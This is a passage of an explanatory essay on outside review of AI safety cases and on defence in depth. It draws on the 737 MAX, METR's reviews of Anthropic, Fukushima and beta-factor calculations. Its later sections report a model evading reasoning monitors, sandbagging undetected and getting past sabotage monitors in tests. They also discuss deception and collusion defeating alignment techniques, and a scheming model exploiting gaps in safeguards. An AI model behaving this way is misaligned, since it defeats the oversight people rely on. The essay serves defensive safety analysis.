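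The safety argument for an earlier American collider also contained a flaw, which the original experts had missed. It relied partly on the Earth's survival, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, even if most planets had not. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and still found the risk to be tiny.

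Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, adding independent arguments, and having a team of critics challenge the team that wrote the assessment. Outside review is mainly meant to lower P(not A) in the formula. Reviewers may find flaws that the authors can then repair, and a hard search that finds none is a reason to trust the argument more.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

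The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had far more authority over Boeing than the physicists had over CERN, since no airliner can carry passengers in the United States without its approval. But under a programme that Congress created, the FAA delegates some of the checking to manufacturers, and certain Boeing employees act as its authorised representatives. The advantage of this arrangement is that Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than anyone else, but they also work for a company that wants the approval.

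The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. On two flights the sensor was wrong, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed. The crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight less than five months later, killed 346 people.

After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system and had played down its novelty. Good Morning America reports that this let the company avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that Boeing hid the software's existence from pilots.

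Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one of the authorised representatives at Boeing raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. The committee counted this failure among the core causes of the crashes.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The FAA's head had told Congress that the system was not broken, though he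 conceded it could improve.

The classification of MCAS seems the most instructive mistake. A reviewer with limited time looks most closely at whatever the developer calls dangerous, so a developer can weaken a review by understating a hazard, even if it answers every question. After two crashes, the FAA required MCAS to use two sensors instead of one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers of AI have no legal authority like the FAA's, but some now get a good deal of information. Since October 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. METR agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage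 Risk Report* (2025). It had read the drafts both with and without Anthropic's redactions, so it could judge whether they hid anything important.

METR also saw an unredacted version of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too.

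The sharpest disagreement came in May 2026, over an Anthropic report arguing that there was little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating AI research. The argument rested partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR still disagreed in an updated review that considered the changes Anthropic planned to make. Neither the report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic was already working with.

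METR had much less information for its October review of how Anthropic assessed the danger from misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that they saw only the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.

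METR carried out a much deeper investigation from August to the end of October. It studied training data, computing resources and results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

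Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of progress, so these findings mattered for its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further after reading her colleagues' work and said Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

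### Evidence that only the reviewer can see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of the missing evidence, but other researchers can't repeat its analysis.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This defence is reasonable, but a company could use it to justify redacting almost any evidence about how it builds its models.

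The flawed-argument formula gives a rough idea of how much less a review reassures people who can't see the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if the argument in a safety case is sound and 5% if it is flawed, and that there is a 20% chance it is flawed. The total risk is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1.1%. A reviewer who examines all the evidence and finds no flaw might lower the 20% to 10%, which reduces the estimated risk to about 0.6%. Members of the public, who have only the reviewer's word, might reasonably lower it to 15%, which gives a risk of about 0.8%.

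### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes terms better than those of most earlier reviews. The six METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, but Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

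Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will get less. Those in its lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
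| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what staff tell them before they publish it, unless they can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
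| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi is glad that OpenAI is doing this and thinks the assessors are credible, but denies that it fulfils Altman's pledge. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though assessors can ask to speak to others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the Slack messages of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

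The 737 MAX case suggests that Von Arx is right to care about this. The concern about repeated activation existed inside Boeing for two years before the first crash. An outside reviewer who saw only the documents Boeing had prepared and spoke only to people Boeing had chosen would probably have missed it, but one who read the engineers' messages might have found it.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

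Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic, while admitting the parallel is imperfect, compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and an evaluator who makes trouble at one company may not be invited by the next.

Anthropic says an evaluator should have no financial or operational dependence on the company it reviews. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and will receive payment directly from it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots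 with non-profits that would cover their own costs, which would remove one source of pressure but limit the work to what donors will fund.

Employees also need some freedom to speak with outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who saw the dismissals may now hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem.

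### Illinois's audit law

All these arrangements are voluntary. Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the Act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the audit requirement begins only in January 2028. No developer has therefore had to undergo one yet.

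According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and an independent auditor must examine them every year. The law also sets rules for publishing the results. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must have suitable experience and access to all necessary materials. On paper, this is more access than OpenAI's assessors have, and a company can't cancel the audit when relations with the auditor become awkward.

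The developer still hires the auditor, however, and the auditor's task is to check whether the developer follows its own framework. A developer could write an undemanding framework and follow it perfectly, which is similar to DeFazio's complaint about the 737 MAX. Members of Congress have drafted a bill to have the federal government license auditors. Licensing would help with expertise and independence, but developers would still choose which licensed auditor to hire.

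An auditor also lacks a regulator's power to withhold permission. The Health and Safety Executive could keep an oil platform from operating until the agency accepted the company's safety case, and the FAA can ground an airliner. METR can publish its disagreement, as it did in May, but Anthropic decides how to respond. Anthropic's pause in the general release of new models in late November was voluntary. The physicists who reviewed the LHC had no power to stop it either, but they were checking an argument that could be settled once, for a machine whose energy they knew.

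### In place of physics and a natural record

Better contracts and laws could give AI reviewers access, independence and legal power, but expertise is harder to supply because much of the knowledge does not exist yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations are less accurate for systems of many interacting agents than for single models.

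METR had no settled theory to work from in its investigation of Anthropic, so it fitted trends to benchmark scores, computing records and interviews. It found no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. The rate of progress had surprised METR too, according to Zvi. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outside researchers, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year.

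The reviews are still useful. METR found real weaknesses in Anthropic's argument in May, and the outside review of DeepMind's safety case found defeaters that DeepMind had not listed. Reviewers can find a bad inference without a complete theory of the subject. Certifying that no serious mistake remains is much harder, and somebody would need that assurance before relying on a safety case for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

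Cosmic rays are useful evidence about the LHC's safety because the most energetic carry about 10²⁰ electronvolts, a thousand times more than they need to match the LHC. The closest thing to such a natural record for AI is the conduct of earlier models, which people have used on an enormous scale without a catastrophe. But that record only covers models less capable than the next one, which makes it much weaker evidence, as the cosmic-ray record would be if every ray ever recorded had fallen just short of the LHC's energy.

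## Fukushima's backup power and AI safeguards that fail together

Every substitute for learning from failure has gaps, so engineers rarely rely on just one. They combine several safeguards, hoping that each will stop some of the accidents the others miss. This approach is called defence in depth. The psychologist James Reason compared it to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. OpenAI names defence in depth as one of its core safety principles.

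The method works well if the safeguards fail for different reasons, but much less well if several fail at once for the same underlying reason, which is called a common-cause failure. This happened to the backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011.

### Thirteen generators and one wave

On the afternoon of 11 March a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's east coast. Three of the plant's six reactors were running, and they shut down automatically. Their fuel still gave off decay heat, and the plant needed electricity to remove it, but the earthquake had cut off all outside power. The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators for this situation. One was out of service for maintenance, and the rest started automatically. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the plant had responded as its designers intended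 up to this point.

About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami reached a height of 14 to 15 metres at the site, where the seawalls were designed for 5.5 metres. The water wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled ten of the generators. It also flooded the lower floors of the buildings, which held generators, batteries and the switchgear that distributed their power.

The other three generators were air-cooled, so they did not need the pumps. Two of them stood on a ground floor and seem to have escaped damage, but the water ruined their switchgear in the basement below. The third, at Unit 6, stood above the flood and was the only generator that kept supplying power.

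The plant also had batteries, and its designers had planned for it to survive eight hours without the generators. But the flooding knocked out battery power at Units 1, 2 and 4 within about 15 minutes. Operators at Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level or pressure in their reactors. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that their emergency procedures were little help because they assumed that the control panels would work.

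Unit 1 even had a cooling system that returned water to the reactor by gravity. Operators had closed its valves just before the wave arrived to control the reactor's pressure, as their procedures required. Without power, they could not tell that the valves were shut or reopen them from the control room. Some of the indicator lights came back about two and a half hours later.

The fuel melted in all three reactors that had been running. Unit 6's generator also powered Unit 5 from the next morning, through a connection engineers had planned years earlier for such an emergency. These connections joined the reactors only in pairs, so Units 1 to 4 could not draw power from Unit 6's generator.

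Testing each generator separately would not have revealed the problem, since the generators worked that afternoon until the water came. The designers had used two cooling methods, which was useful, but a generator still could not supply power if its switchgear was in a flooded basement.

### The beta-factor calculation

Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards, and each fails to stop 10% of attempts at serious harm. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail on the same attempt is:

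0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. It splits each safeguard's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause disables every safeguard at once. The shared fraction is called beta, or β. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *Q*, the chance that they all fail is approximately:

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ

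If a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, then for three safeguards this is:

0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%

That is twenty times the figure for independent safeguards. The table shows what happens as a developer adds more safeguards of the same kind.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a fifth of failures are shared |
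|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2% |

When safeguards can fail from a shared cause, adding a fourth does almost nothing to reduce the risk, and neither does adding six more. Even if only 1% of failures were shared, ten safeguards that each fail once in 10 attempts would all fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in 10 billion if their failures were independent.

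Engineers estimate beta from operating records by counting how many components failed together for the same reason. For example, suppose some plants have two generators each, and their records show 90 occasions when one generator failed alone and five when a shared cause stopped both. That makes 100 generator failures, of which ten were shared, so beta is 10%. If a type of component is rare, engineers start from figures for similar components and adjust them as records accumulate. More elaborate models distinguish the failure of two components out of three from the failure of all three.

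Records of ordinary breakdowns are a poor guide to a disaster that has not happened, so engineers have to study floods and earthquakes separately. AI developers have few records even of ordinary failures, and a new model may fail in different ways from the model those records describe.

### Separate programs with the same mistakes

Having different people or companies build each safeguard does not guarantee that the safeguards will fail independently. Nancy Leveson and John Knight tested this in the 1980s by having programmers write separate programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

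*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Five agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the original program, and these too had substantial failures in common. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

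This matters because developers increasingly use AI to check AI, and copies of one model may share blind spots. A monitor from another company may help, but *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that researchers have also found correlated errors between different companies' models.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether techniques for aligning AI have the same weaknesses. They consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

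- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay its "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that it involves.
- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
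- Models carry what they learned in alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

They then judge which of these conditions could defeat each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it is supposed to work | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, using principles that people wrote | 6 |
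| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to do better than its supervisor | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |
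| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. But all three could fail under the same five conditions, so using them together may add little protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those conditions, but Dung and Mai expect private companies to find them too expensive. Dangerous generalisation is the most widely shared weakness and threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

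They recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same way as the rest. In the beta-factor example, two safeguards that share a fifth of their failures both fail 2.6% of the time. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind reduces this to 2.05%, but adding an unrelated one that fails 30% of the time reduces it to about 0.8%.

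Dung and Mai's most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, because only one of the seven conditions, dangerous generalisation, clearly makes both fail. They want more research on whether debate can fit into normal training and on how models generalise. They also suggest that publicly funded projects could develop Scientist AI, since they would face less competitive pressure.

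The debate proposal looks less secure if early deception, which could defeat representation engineering, occurs alongside collusion, which could defeat debate. A model that hides its goals from its developers seems more likely than most to collude against them, so the two safeguards might still fail together.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and readers should not rely on it too heavily. They marked each weakness as present, absent or unclear, without estimating how likely it is, so nobody can calculate a beta from their results. Some of their judgements are also debatable. For instance, they marked deception and collusion as absent for iterated amplification in their table, but wrote in the text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and safety tests, which could add a different kind of protection.

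### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and others described monitoring a model's written reasoning as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

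This one change could weaken several safeguards at once, because they all depend partly on the text of a model's reasoning. Developers read that text to catch misbehaviour while an agent is working, to notice when the model recognises a test, and to check whether it is sandbagging. Outside investigators read it after an incident, and a safety case may rely on all of these checks. Similarly, two of Fukushima's air-cooled generators depended on switchgear in one basement.

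The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they do not show that the model hides its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied partly on written reasoning, a model that wrote down less would also receive fewer flags.

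OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. The classifiers it already runs on models' internal activity are a step in that direction, because they can still work when the text reveals nothing.

### Why diverse safeguards still help

Using several safeguards is still worthwhile. In the beta-factor example, three partly dependent safeguards fail together only a fifth as often as one fails alone. According to SONE's summary, *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the IAEA similarly found that defence in depth was still valid but that the layers needed more independence and diversity.

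Diverse safeguards can even do better than independent ones. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attempts at sabotage, and that half of all attempts are hard for a given monitor to spot. It misses 18% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones. If both monitors find the same attempts hard, the chance that both miss one is:

½ × 0.18² + ½ × 0.02² ≈ 1.6%

If the attempts that are hard for one monitor are easy for the other, the chance is:

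0.18 × 0.02 ≈ 0.4%

If two monitors failed independently, 1% of attacks would get past both. A developer should therefore look for safeguards that have different weaknesses. For example, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning might miss an attack that the model never mentions, but a network block could stop it regardless of what the model wrote.

### How to test for independence

The most direct way to test whether two safeguards fail together is to run both on the same attempts and count how often both fail. Suppose each misses 100 out of 1,000 staged attempts. If their failures are independent, about ten attempts should get past both. If 40 do, the second safeguard fails on 40% of the attempts that the first misses, so it is a much worse backup than its overall failure rate of 10% suggests.

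The results can be hard to interpret. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes an earlier study of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. A different pair of defences stood out when the researchers changed how they labelled the results, so they concluded that their data could not settle the question. They had also tested only one model against one attacker.

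Developers can also test whether safeguards are independent by removing something that several of them might depend on. If developers hide a model's written reasoning from every monitor and most of the monitors stop working, those monitors were not independent. Fukushima's engineers could have run a similar test on paper by asking which equipment would still work if the basements flooded. These tests can show independence only under the conditions that somebody thought to try.

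They also treat failures as chance events, which is reasonable for a tsunami but not for a scheming model. If 0.1% of attempts would get past all three safeguards, a model that could recognise those openings would find one in about every 1,000 opportunities, and it could behave well until then. Testers therefore need to attack all the safeguards together, as researchers in AI control try to do, and not just multiply the failure rates from separate tests.
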